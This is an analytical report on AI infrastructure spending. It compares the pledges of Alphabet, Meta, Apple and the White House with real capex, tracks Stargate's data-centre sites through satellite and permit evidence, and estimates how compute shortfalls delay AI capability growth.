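At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. The purchase commitments alone are more than four and a half times its expected 2026 capex, but they are a poor guide to annual spending because they run over several years and include energy and inventory. Alphabet has begun selling systems built on its own AI chips, and parts it buys for resale are not capex.

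Commitments also make double counting easy. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity. That averages about $7 billion a year. Microsoft will presumably provide some of the capacity from data centres it builds with its own capex, and some through suppliers such as IREN, which buy their own GPUs. The same GPU could then appear in Anthropic's commitments, Microsoft's capex (as a finance lease), the supplier's capex and Nvidia's sales.

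The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count spending at only one stage. For a forecast of compute, the best stage is usually when the eventual owner buys the hardware. Customers' commitments are then evidence that the owner will be able to pay, and are not added to the total.

### What Apple and Meta promised the government

Companies define spending much more broadly in their promises to governments than in their forecasts to investors. In February 2025 Apple said it would spend more than $500 billion in the United States over four years, and in August it raised this to $600 billion. The first announcement covered payments to thousands of suppliers, wages, offices, data centres, and television productions in 20 states. Most of these are ordinary costs of running the company.

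The investment part is much smaller. Apple's worldwide capital spending was about $12.7 billion in the year to September 2025. Four years at that rate would total $51 billion, or 8 per cent of the pledge, even if Apple spent all of it in the United States.

Apple gave a more useful breakdown of an earlier promise, its January 2018 announcement that it would contribute $350 billion to the US economy over five years. About $75 billion of this was planned capital spending, support for manufacturers and a one-off tax payment on foreign profits. The remaining $275 billion equalled five years of its existing spending with American suppliers, which it estimated at $55 billion a year. Nearly four-fifths of the total therefore continued its existing spending.

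In 2021 Apple replaced that promise with one of $430 billion over five years, saying it was well ahead of the 2018 goal. The 2018, 2021 and 2025 plans overlap, so adding their totals would count several years twice. They work out at $70 billion, $86 billion and $150 billion a year. At $86 billion a year, Apple would have spent $344 billion over the four years of the latest plan, so at most $256 billion of the $600 billion, or 43 per cent, is an increase. The true share is probably lower, because Apple was already spending faster than it had promised.

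By its own account, Apple kept its 2018 promise early. The promise consisted mainly of supplier bills and wages, so it was very easy to keep as long as the company went on selling phones. Keeping it is weak evidence of spending on new factories or data centres.

Meta's $600 billion promise contains far more AI investment. Susan Li, its finance chief, said soon after the dinner that the figure covered all of Meta's US investment plans through 2028, including data centres and hiring costs. How demanding the promise is depends on how much of Meta's ordinary business spending one counts.

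On the widest reading, Meta could keep the promise without increasing its spending. In 2025 it spent $72 billion on capex and had $99 billion in expenses other than depreciation, a total of $171 billion. (Depreciation is excluded because it spreads the cost of earlier capex over later years, so including it would count the same servers twice.) Four years at that level would come to about $685 billion, although this figure is worldwide and the pledge is for the United States.

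The promise is much harder to keep if only capex counts. Meta's capex for 2025 and the middle of its October forecast for 2026 come to $212 billion. To reach $600 billion by the end of 2028, it would have to spend about $194 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, nearly 40 per cent more than in 2026. Meta might well do that if the boom continues. But Zuckerberg's figure doesn't help predict whether it will, because Meta could claim to have kept the promise whether its spending stayed flat or grew quickly. After giving the number at the dinner, Zuckerberg was overheard telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted.

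### The White House's running total

The White House keeps a public list of investments that it credits to Trump. In November 2025 the list totaled $9.6 trillion, while Trump was claiming $18 trillion or more. The list included promises from Apple and Meta of $600 billion each.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, said in April 2025 that it planned to produce "up to" half a trillion dollars of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years, working with manufacturers such as TSMC and Foxconn. The White House listed this as a $500 billion investment, but the figure is the maximum value of the goods Nvidia hopes to make and sell, rather than an amount it pledged to invest. The buyers of those goods include cloud companies and Stargate, which has its own $500 billion entry, so the White House list can count the same server twice, once when Nvidia's partners build it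 and again when a customer pays for it.

In June 2025 the memory-chip maker Micron published a plan to invest about $200 billion in the United States, with $150 billion for manufacturing and $50 billion for research. Only $30 billion of this was additional to its earlier plans, so the share of new money in the spending formula is 15 per cent.

Bloomberg Economics concluded in November 2025 that about $7 trillion of the $9.6 trillion list was real investment pledges. Much of the rest was promises to buy American goods or increase trade. Qatar's entry, for instance, came from an agreement to generate $1.2 trillion of "economic exchange". CNN's fact-checkers had found the same problem in an earlier, $8.8 trillion version of the list.

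These checks remove entries of the wrong kind, but they don't test whether anyone will spend the remaining $7 trillion, or how much of it companies would have spent anyway. The second question matters because American businesses already invest around $4 trillion a year in buildings, equipment, software and research. Spread over four years, $7 trillion would be $1.75 trillion a year. If all of it were new, business investment would rise by more than two-fifths, which would be obvious in the national accounts.

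Some of the foreign pledges also run for much longer than four years. The United Arab Emirates promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, which averages $140 billion a year even if it pays in full. For the companies on the list that publish capex forecasts, a forecaster can skip the White House figure and start from what they tell investors. The governments and private firms on the list usually publish no such forecast, so their record of past payments is the next best guide.

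## Stargate and other giant data-centre projects: checking a pledge on the ground

Stargate is also on the White House list, but it publishes no accounts or capex forecast. Its spending is spread across the accounts of Oracle, SoftBank and several private developers, and no filing gives the total. However, a campus that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, so outsiders can estimate the spending by counting buildings, cooling units and chips.

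### From the White House to five building sites

In January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank appeared with Trump and promised to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years. According to Quantilus' *AI Megaproject Alert*, OpenAI said the partners would begin by deploying $100 billion immediately. Within hours Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote that they didn't have the money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied this. Prices on an early prediction market implied a chance of about 27 per cent that the partners would keep the promise.

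In July 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Stargate still had not completed any data-centre deals. Work at the one busy site, in Abilene, Texas, began before the pledge. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, dates the first land clearing there to May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event. Spending on at least the first two of Abilene's eight buildings was therefore not new.

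In September 2025 the partners named five more sites. According to Fortune (2025), these brought the plan to nearly 7 gigawatts (GW) and more than $400 billion over three years. One gigawatt could supply roughly 750,000 American homes. Oracle would develop three under an expanded agreement with OpenAI, first signed in July, for up to 4.5 GW and more than $300 billion over five years. SoftBank would develop the other two, which OpenAI said could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. Reuters reported that by the end of October a campus in Michigan had raised the totals to more than 8 GW and $450 billion.

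Part of this growth came from relabelling. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* points out that the partners had started using the Stargate name for many of OpenAI's computing deals. The 7 GW included capacity from an $11.9 billion contract OpenAI had signed in March with CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company.

OpenAI also dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW and moved that capacity to other locations, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Microsoft took over the adjoining 900-megawatt (MW) site, so the United States may not lose any computing power even though Stargate's Texas campus is smaller than planned. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that the group also halted planned data centres in the UK and Norway.

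MEED also says that in December 2025 Oracle moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028. Oracle denied this when Bloomberg first reported it, saying that no site it needed for its contract was late. Both accounts could be accurate if the contract allowed later dates than those the companies had been working towards.

### The $100 billion letter

The day before OpenAI named the five sites, it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia. Lichtenberg (2025) described Nvidia as pledging up to $100 billion to OpenAI, which would install at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. A letter of intent usually sets out a proposed deal without obliging either company to complete it. In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the two companies had still not completed a definitive agreement.

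By the end of January 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that doubts inside Nvidia had stalled the plan. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Three weeks later, eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the companies had abandoned the plan and that Nvidia would buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead.

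Even if Nvidia paid the whole $30 billion, the realisation ratio would be at most 0.3, and the money would be less tied to a specific purpose, since a company can spend the proceeds of a share sale on anything. The wording was some warning of this, because "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, and the letter was not binding. Adding the $100 billion to Stargate's $500 billion would also have counted many of the same chips twice.

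### A campus in Ohio and a claim of full funding

OpenAI's largest lease, from August 2026, is for a campus on and around a former uranium-enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes 8 GW of computing equipment and 10 GW of new power generation, which is why some reports call it a 10 GW campus. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own it. Axios reports a ten-year lease, but Nvidia (2026), a party to the deal, says twenty years.

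Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments, close to the sum in the abandoned letter. Under the letter Nvidia would have paid OpenAI, but under the guarantee it pays SB Energy, and only if OpenAI defaults. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that it takes effect in phases as buildings become ready, and that Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. She expected the first phase in fiscal 2029 (the year to January 2029). Nvidia may never pay any of the $105 billion, so it doesn't belong in a total of AI investment.

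Huang rejected the criticism that the deal was circular, with a supplier propping up its own customer, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is a fair answer as long as OpenAI can pay, but the landlord's request for a $105 billion third-party guarantee suggests it was not confident of that.

OpenAI pays only as completed capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. If the buildings are late, SB Energy and its lenders bear the cost. OpenAI (2026) expects construction to last until 2032, with the first capacity in 2028, so most of the Ohio money will arrive after Stargate's four-year period ends.

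Oracle made the strongest funding claim on 20 November 2026, when it said that it had secured all the money it needs for its OpenAI contract, that its Abilene campus was "nearly complete", and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) links the claim to a $20 billion sale of debt and shares earlier that month. That sale followed a February plan to raise $50 billion.

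The claim covers Oracle's contract but not SoftBank's sites or the Ohio campus. Some of the funding is vendor financing, in which suppliers let a buyer pay later, rather than cash. Oracle expects no positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year (December 2027 to May 2028). It depends on borrowed money until then, and on OpenAI paying its bills afterwards. Still, lenders and shareholders have now put up tens of billions of dollars, which is much better evidence than the speeches of January 2025.

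### How to read a building site

Several kinds of public evidence bear on whether a data centre is really going up, and each has a blind spot.

| Evidence | Example from Stargate | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and share sales | Oracle's $20 billion in November 2026 | When the company will spend it, and on which site |
| Permits | Texas filings with a completion date for each building in Shackelford County | Whether the plan has changed since |
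| Power contracts | A Michigan utility's date for full power, December 2027 | Whether the buildings will be ready to use it |
| Satellite images | Two buildings in Wisconsin about half roofed in July 2026 | Whether there are chips inside |
| Chip deliveries | Oracle's count of megawatts handed over at Abilene | Little, if the company's word is good |

The rows are roughly in the order the evidence appears. Money and permits come first and are the cheapest to abandon. Chips come last and account for most of the cost.

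Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it estimates a data centre's power from images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so researchers count the cooling units outside a building and estimate each one's capacity from its size and fans. They divide the total capacity by an overhead factor to get the IT power, which is the power that servers and network equipment draw. They then multiply the IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 to get total facility power, which also covers cooling and lighting.

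Epoch AI checked this method against a permit for a Google building in Omaha. The model estimated 210.5 MW for the building's seven cooling towers, and the water flow in the permit implied almost the same figure. In other cases, the estimates ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of a reference value. Errors can be much larger when researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

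A building's power use is simpler to calculate when the number of chips is known. Each building at Abilene has about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which draw up to 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' total power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the equipment. This gives about 104 MW per building, close to the 103 MW that Crusoe, the developer, reported.

### Why the estimate for Abilene halved in a week

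On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI published a review of Stargate's seven American sites. It counted more than 9 GW of planned capacity and one site running, Abilene, at 0.6 GW. On 23 April Epoch AI lowered the Abilene figure to 0.3 GW.

The first estimate for the Texas site, 0.6 GW, was too high because it assumed that four of the eight buildings were running. All four looked finished in a March satellite image, and a regulatory filing had the fourth due by then. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is only two buildings' worth. Oracle was counting IT power and Epoch AI was counting total power, so the 200 MW became about 0.3 GW after adding cooling and other overheads. The first estimate was therefore about twice the corrected figure, not three times, as a direct comparison of 200 MW with 0.6 GW would suggest.

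Installing and testing tens of thousands of chips takes months after the roof and chillers are in place, and satellite images don't show this work. One clue Epoch AI had noticed was that fewer cars were parked beside the third and fourth buildings than beside the first two. It now estimates that the third and fourth buildings started running in late May.

The latest figure has a similar weakness. In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings to OpenAI, or 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's page now lists all eight buildings and 824 MW as of 1 November, but the last two are an extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before Building 3 began running. Nearly three weeks after the estimated date, Oracle was still calling the campus "nearly complete". Only 618 MW is confirmed so far, though 824 MW is likely.

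### From gigawatts to dollars

Epoch AI assumes that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and power equipment. Its pages on the seven sites give these totals:

| Site | IT power (MW) | Cost ($bn) | Latest dated evidence | Fully running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | 31.2 | 618 MW delivered, September 2026 | November 2026 |
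| Lordstown, Ohio | 214 | 8.1 | Roof mostly on, July 2026 | March 2027 |
| Shackelford, Texas | 1,400 | 53.0 | Framing on three buildings, April 2026 | November 2028 |
| New Mexico | 1,750 | 66.3 | Structural work, June 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Milam, Texas | 857 | 32.5 | First building framed, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Michigan | 988 | 37.4 | Groundwork, March 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Wisconsin | 902 | 34.2 | Two buildings half roofed, July 2026 | End of 2028 |
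| Total | 6,935 | 262.7 | | |

So the seven sites would cost about $263 billion, or 53 per cent of the $500 billion pledged. The most common mistake is to multiply the April review's 9.6 GW of *total* power by $38 billion per GW, which gives $365 billion and overstates the cost by nearly 40 per cent.

The partners' own price is higher, at more than $400 billion for nearly 7 GW, or about $58 billion per gigawatt. Reuters reports that industry executives put the cost at around $50 billion. At that price per gigawatt of IT power, the seven sites would cost $347 billion. The partners may be including financing, electricity or replacement chips. Stargate's buildings may also be unusually expensive, because several have their own power plants. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts a typical building, with power but no chips, at $9–11 billion per gigawatt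 and says Stargate's cost more. It compares Abilene with an Amazon campus in Indiana that started at around the same time but relied on the grid. By March 2026, Amazon's campus had more than 1 GW running, five times as much as Stargate.

The same prices give an upper limit on what the partners have spent so far. A year after the announcement, the running part of Abilene was worth about $7.8 billion, compared with the $100 billion promised "immediately". The whole campus is now worth about $31 billion. The other six sites had no chips running when Epoch AI last checked, and finishing all their buildings would cost about $73 billion at $12 billion per gigawatt. The total would then be about $105 billion, or 21 per cent of the pledge after 46 per cent of the time. Actual spending is probably well below that because construction had barely begun at some sites, although deposits on chips would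 add to it.

### Late, cancelled and never started

Stargate's delays are fairly ordinary for the industry. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate found more than a quarter of the 110 data-centre projects due to open in 2025 were late. Sightline expected 2026 to be worse. According to Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026), it counted 140 projects totalling 16 GW due that year and thought 30 to 50 per cent would be delayed.

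The shortfall could be larger when measured by capacity. TechSpot reports that only about 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction in the spring. A big data centre takes more than a year to build, so most of the other 11 GW had little chance of opening by December. Large projects are presumably slower than small ones, which would explain how half the projects could be on time while two-thirds of the capacity was not.

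It is unclear how much of this capacity is in the United States. TechSpot treats the 16 GW as a US figure, while Latitude Media applies Sightline's forecast to the world. KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026), a local station's report, gives up to 12 GW for the United States, with about a third of projects started. In all three reports, only about a third of what companies had promised for the year was being built.

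Sightline's database had nine cancelled projects in February, equivalent to under 4 per cent of the 250 due in 2025 and 2026. The true number may be higher, because companies seldom announce that they have given up. Nearly a third of corporate emissions targets for 2020 disappeared without comment, and data-centre plans could disappear the same way. Epoch AI's database can't be used to count these abandoned plans, because it lists only sites where construction has begun and completion looks likely.

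The main causes of delay are shortages of power and electrical equipment, and local opposition. On-site gas plants avoid the queue for a grid connection but cost more. Sightline counted more than ten new proposals for state moratoriums on data centres in one month. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents are still fighting the Michigan site. Tom's Hardware reports that the satellite-analysis firm SynMax saw signs of possible delay at 40 per cent of the sites it studied, including Stargate's in Shackelford and Milam counties. The companies involved denied any delays.

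### Foxconn in Wisconsin

People who doubt Stargate often bring up an earlier White House announcement. In July 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, promised to spend $10 billion on a display-screen factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and to employ up to 13,000 people. In April 2021 it signed a new agreement with the state that cut the planned investment to $672 million, 7 per cent of the original figure, and the planned jobs to 1,454.

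Satellite images alone would have been misleading. Foxconn cleared land and put up several large buildings, and local governments spent heavily on land, roads and water pipes to serve them. But Foxconn never installed the production lines for large screens that were supposed to account for most of the spending. Checking for equipment would have revealed the problem years before the new agreement, and in a data centre the equipment to check for is chips.

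On that test, Stargate is doing far better than Foxconn's Wisconsin project. Twenty months after Stargate was announced, Oracle had delivered 618 MW of working computers, and OpenAI had a use for them. Foxconn never found enough reason to make large screens in Wisconsin. Both announcers could shrink their plans without losing much, as OpenAI did with the Abilene expansion.

Mount Pleasant eventually got investment, but as in Guizhou, it came from other companies rather than from the original pledge. Microsoft bought land there and is building one of its largest AI data centres, though Epoch AI notes that Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025.

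### Broken, or late and on track?

On Epoch AI's dates, the value of Stargate's running sites would grow like this:

| By | New sites running | Total IT power | Total cost | Share of $500bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Abilene | 0.8 GW | $31bn | 6% |
| End of 2027 | Lordstown, three Shackelford buildings | 1.5 GW | $55bn | 11% |
| November 2028 | Seven more Shackelford buildings | 2.4 GW | $92bn | 18% |
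| End of 2028 | New Mexico, Milam, Michigan, Wisconsin | 6.9 GW | $263bn | 53% |

Nearly two-thirds of the money falls on the last day of 2028, three weeks before the four years end. This is partly because Epoch AI gives a single finishing date for each of those four sites, though some of their buildings will open sooner. The dates are also deliberately cautious. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, large sites have typically taken 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, which would put Milam's completion around the start of 2028. The same pace would put the other three between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. But that pace comes from sites that were built, and New Mexico is much larger than 1 GW.

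One reading is that the partners have already broken their promise. They did not deploy $100 billion immediately, they extended the Stargate label to older contracts, and the seven sites add up to about half of the headline figure. If this reading is right, more sites will shrink or pass to other companies, especially if OpenAI, the customer for all of them, has trouble raising money. The running total in January 2029 would then be nearer $90 billion than $260 billion.

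The other reading is that the pledge is late but otherwise on track, like the rich countries' climate finance. The seven sites would all be running by the middle of 2029. At 8 GW, the Ohio campus would add about $304 billion, bringing the total to $567 billion by 2032. The partners would have taken about eight years to pass $500 billion, instead of four.

The physical evidence so far favours the second reading, because one campus is almost finished and the other six sites all show construction. Neither reading implies a total of $500 billion by January 2029. A total of roughly $165–250 billion by then, a third to a half of the headline figure, seems more likely than either extreme. That estimate would be higher if the partners' prices are more accurate than Epoch AI's.

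Individual deadlines will be more useful than spending totals for showing which reading is right during 2027, because so little is due to open that year. SoftBank's two sites have until March 2027 to reach the 1.5 GW that OpenAI said was possible. They will almost certainly miss it, since Epoch AI expects only about 0.2 GW of IT power at Lordstown by then. At Shackelford, Oracle said in November 2026 that the handover of Nvidia's newest servers was only weeks away. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, last updated in July, uses Texas filings to estimate that the first building will be finished in February 2027 and fully operating in August. Chips running there by the spring would mean that Oracle is ahead of that schedule, and an idle building in the autumn would support the sceptics.

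In Michigan, the local utility plans to supply full power by December 2027, but that date can slip by a year, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* assumes it will. The best early check on Ohio will be Nvidia's accounts for the year ending January 2029. If no part of the $105 billion guarantee has taken effect by then, the first buildings are late.

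## How much capability a given amount of spending buys

If chips are running at Shackelford by the spring, Oracle will be ahead of schedule, but that would be weak evidence about how good OpenAI's next model will be, because the model's quality depends on what OpenAI runs on the chips. Probably less than $4 of every $100 that companies spend on AI data centres goes to the training runs that produce released models.

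### From capex to a released model

| Step | Share kept | Left of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending | | $100 |
| Servers and network equipment | 68% | $68 |
| Used by the five leading developers | Under 50% | Under $34 |
| Used for research and training | About half | Under $17 |
| Final training runs of released models | 10–23% | Under $2–4 |

The first share comes from Epoch AI's prices for Stargate, in which land, buildings and power equipment account for the other 32 per cent. A given amount of a company's total capex buys less computing capacity than these prices imply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some capex pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity, and for maintaining existing systems.

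Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and xAI together used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Google assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers and companies running freely downloadable models probably use much of the rest.

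The leading developers then divide their compute between research and serving users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users, so research took nearly three-quarters of the total. By 2025 its split was about even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, so about 60 per cent went to research.

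Research's share of Anthropic's computing spending in 2026 is less certain. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. Herrera and Kahn reported $9.7 billion for research computing alone in that half, so their figure probably includes other costs. If the $2.4 billion they gave for serving customers is all computing, research took about 73 per cent of the $8.9 billion, not the 80 per cent their figures imply.

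AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares companies' research computing bills with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its Chinese rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably take a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because experiments often leave chips waiting between jobs.

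A model can be better than its predecessor even if its final training run used less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5, though the size of their final runs alone would have suggested the opposite.

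The money also takes time to have an effect. A gigawatt campus typically takes two to two and a half years to build, and chips then take about three months, possibly six, to go from sale to use. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if the lag was three months and 12 million if it was six. The lag may be shrinking. The cloud company CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it said installation took weeks.

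Developers pay for research several months before they release the resulting model. Denain and Wu allow for this by matching each year's spending with the models released a quarter later, though they assumed this lag rather than measuring it. A chip sold today might therefore contribute to a released model in six to nine months, and a new gigawatt campus in about two and a half to three years.

### Scaling laws

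In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut loss by about 11 per cent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of text used. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

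Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Their main lesson for investors is that progress depends on multiplying compute. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 improves a model about as much as going from 10 to 100, although the second step costs ten times as much.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, not which tasks it can do, and they describe only one way of using compute. Since September 2024, developers have put much more compute into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", but it includes the compute used for answering as well as for training.

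METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure closer to practical ability. Its "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. This doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that the compute OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate over roughly those years, and models how growth in compute could drive growth in time horizons.

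In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms:

*Y = F(AC)*

Researchers improve A by running experiments, which use compute E:

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizon.

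Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes with the same algorithms. The theoretical model predicts that time horizon plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales, forms a straight line. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95 per cent after also correcting for how well each developer had matched model size to data. The largest models improved a little less than the line predicted, and most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

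A more basic problem is that any two things that grow at steady rates will look proportional. The number of AI researchers has also risen, but the model leaves this out for simplicity. The model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research without needing more compute. If that happens, the link between spending and capability will weaken.

### A shortfall is a delay

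If equal multiples of compute give roughly equal gains, a developer that receives less compute than it planned will reach the same capability later. Suppose its planned compute grows *g*-fold a year and it gets only a share *r* of the plan. It reaches each planned level after the extra time it takes compute to grow by a factor of 1/r:

*delay in years = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(g)*

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, a company that gets only half of its planned compute is about six months behind plan.

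The latest measured industry-wide growth is slower. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the rate was about sixfold in 2023 and sees some signs of further slowing, though these are not statistically significant. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a rate of 3.3-fold a year for the total stock of AI compute since 2022. That average includes the 2023 surge, and the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at their present rate.

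| Share of planned compute delivered | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | At 3.3-fold | At 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 months | 1.1 months | 0.9 months |
| 75% | 3.8 months | 2.9 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 25% | 18 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 10% | 30 months | 23 months | 20 months |

The best current estimate is that the industry's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, so a 50 per cent shortfall in spending means a delay of about nine months. Individual developers can differ. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and their computing power should grow somewhat faster than their spending as chips improve.

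The share *r* refers to all of the developer's compute, not just one pledge. If a pledged campus was going to supply a fifth of a developer's compute and only half of it opens, the developer still has 90 per cent of the compute it planned, and the delay is about six weeks. If Stargate were OpenAI's only supplier and delivered a third to a half of its headline figure by January 2029, the delay would be 9 to 14 months. OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, so the delay should be shorter.

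Delay also reduces the share of new computing capacity that a pledge buys. Chips have historically given about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, so a pledge paid in full a year late buys 1.3 times as much computing power. But the industry's purchases have grown 2.5-fold in the meantime, so the pledge buys only about half the share it would have bought on time. The share might be even smaller this year, because Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent.

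Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, reach a similar estimate for a deliberate shortfall. They propose that AI companies move compute out of research that improves capabilities, and estimate that capping such research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, cutting a developer's share from 64 to 15 per cent gives a delay of 13 months at fourfold growth and 19 months at 2.5-fold. Both methods assume that compute drives progress, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

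### Where the formula fails

Better algorithms can shorten the delay. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If a developer could get those improvements without running its own experiments, perhaps from other companies' publications, its effective compute would grow 8.75-fold a year (2.5 × 3.5), and a 50 per cent compute shortfall would delay it by less than four months. But if it has to find the improvements through its own experiments, the shortfall also slows that work. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, once growth is steady, this slowdown exactly offsets the time saved by better algorithms, and the delay returns to nine months. A reasonable range for a 50 per cent shortfall is therefore four to nine months.

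Fixed commitments make the delay longer. Suppose a developer plans for 100 units of compute and needs 30 for experiments it can't skip. If it receives only 50, it has 20 left for everything else instead of 70, so that work is delayed by 16 months instead of nine. Contracts with customers can have the same effect. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which would tempt a developer short of chips to cut research first.

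A developer can also protect its next model by cutting research for the one after. The final training run takes only a tenth to a quarter of research compute, so a company that lost half of its chips could still finish the run by cancelling experiments. The shortfall in capability would appear a year or so later, when the company had fewer new ideas to scale up.

A shortfall of half delays a developer by 20 months if growth is 1.5-fold a year and by seven years if it is 1.1-fold. If growth stops, the developer never catches up and the formula no longer works. Slower growth is quite likely within a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, which would give them about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry, and keeping up fourfold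 growth would require capex to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, to estimate how much the slowdown would delay AI capabilities. AI that succeeds at month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would be seven years. A 50 per cent shortfall in 2031 could therefore matter much more than one today.

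### The frontier as a whole

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

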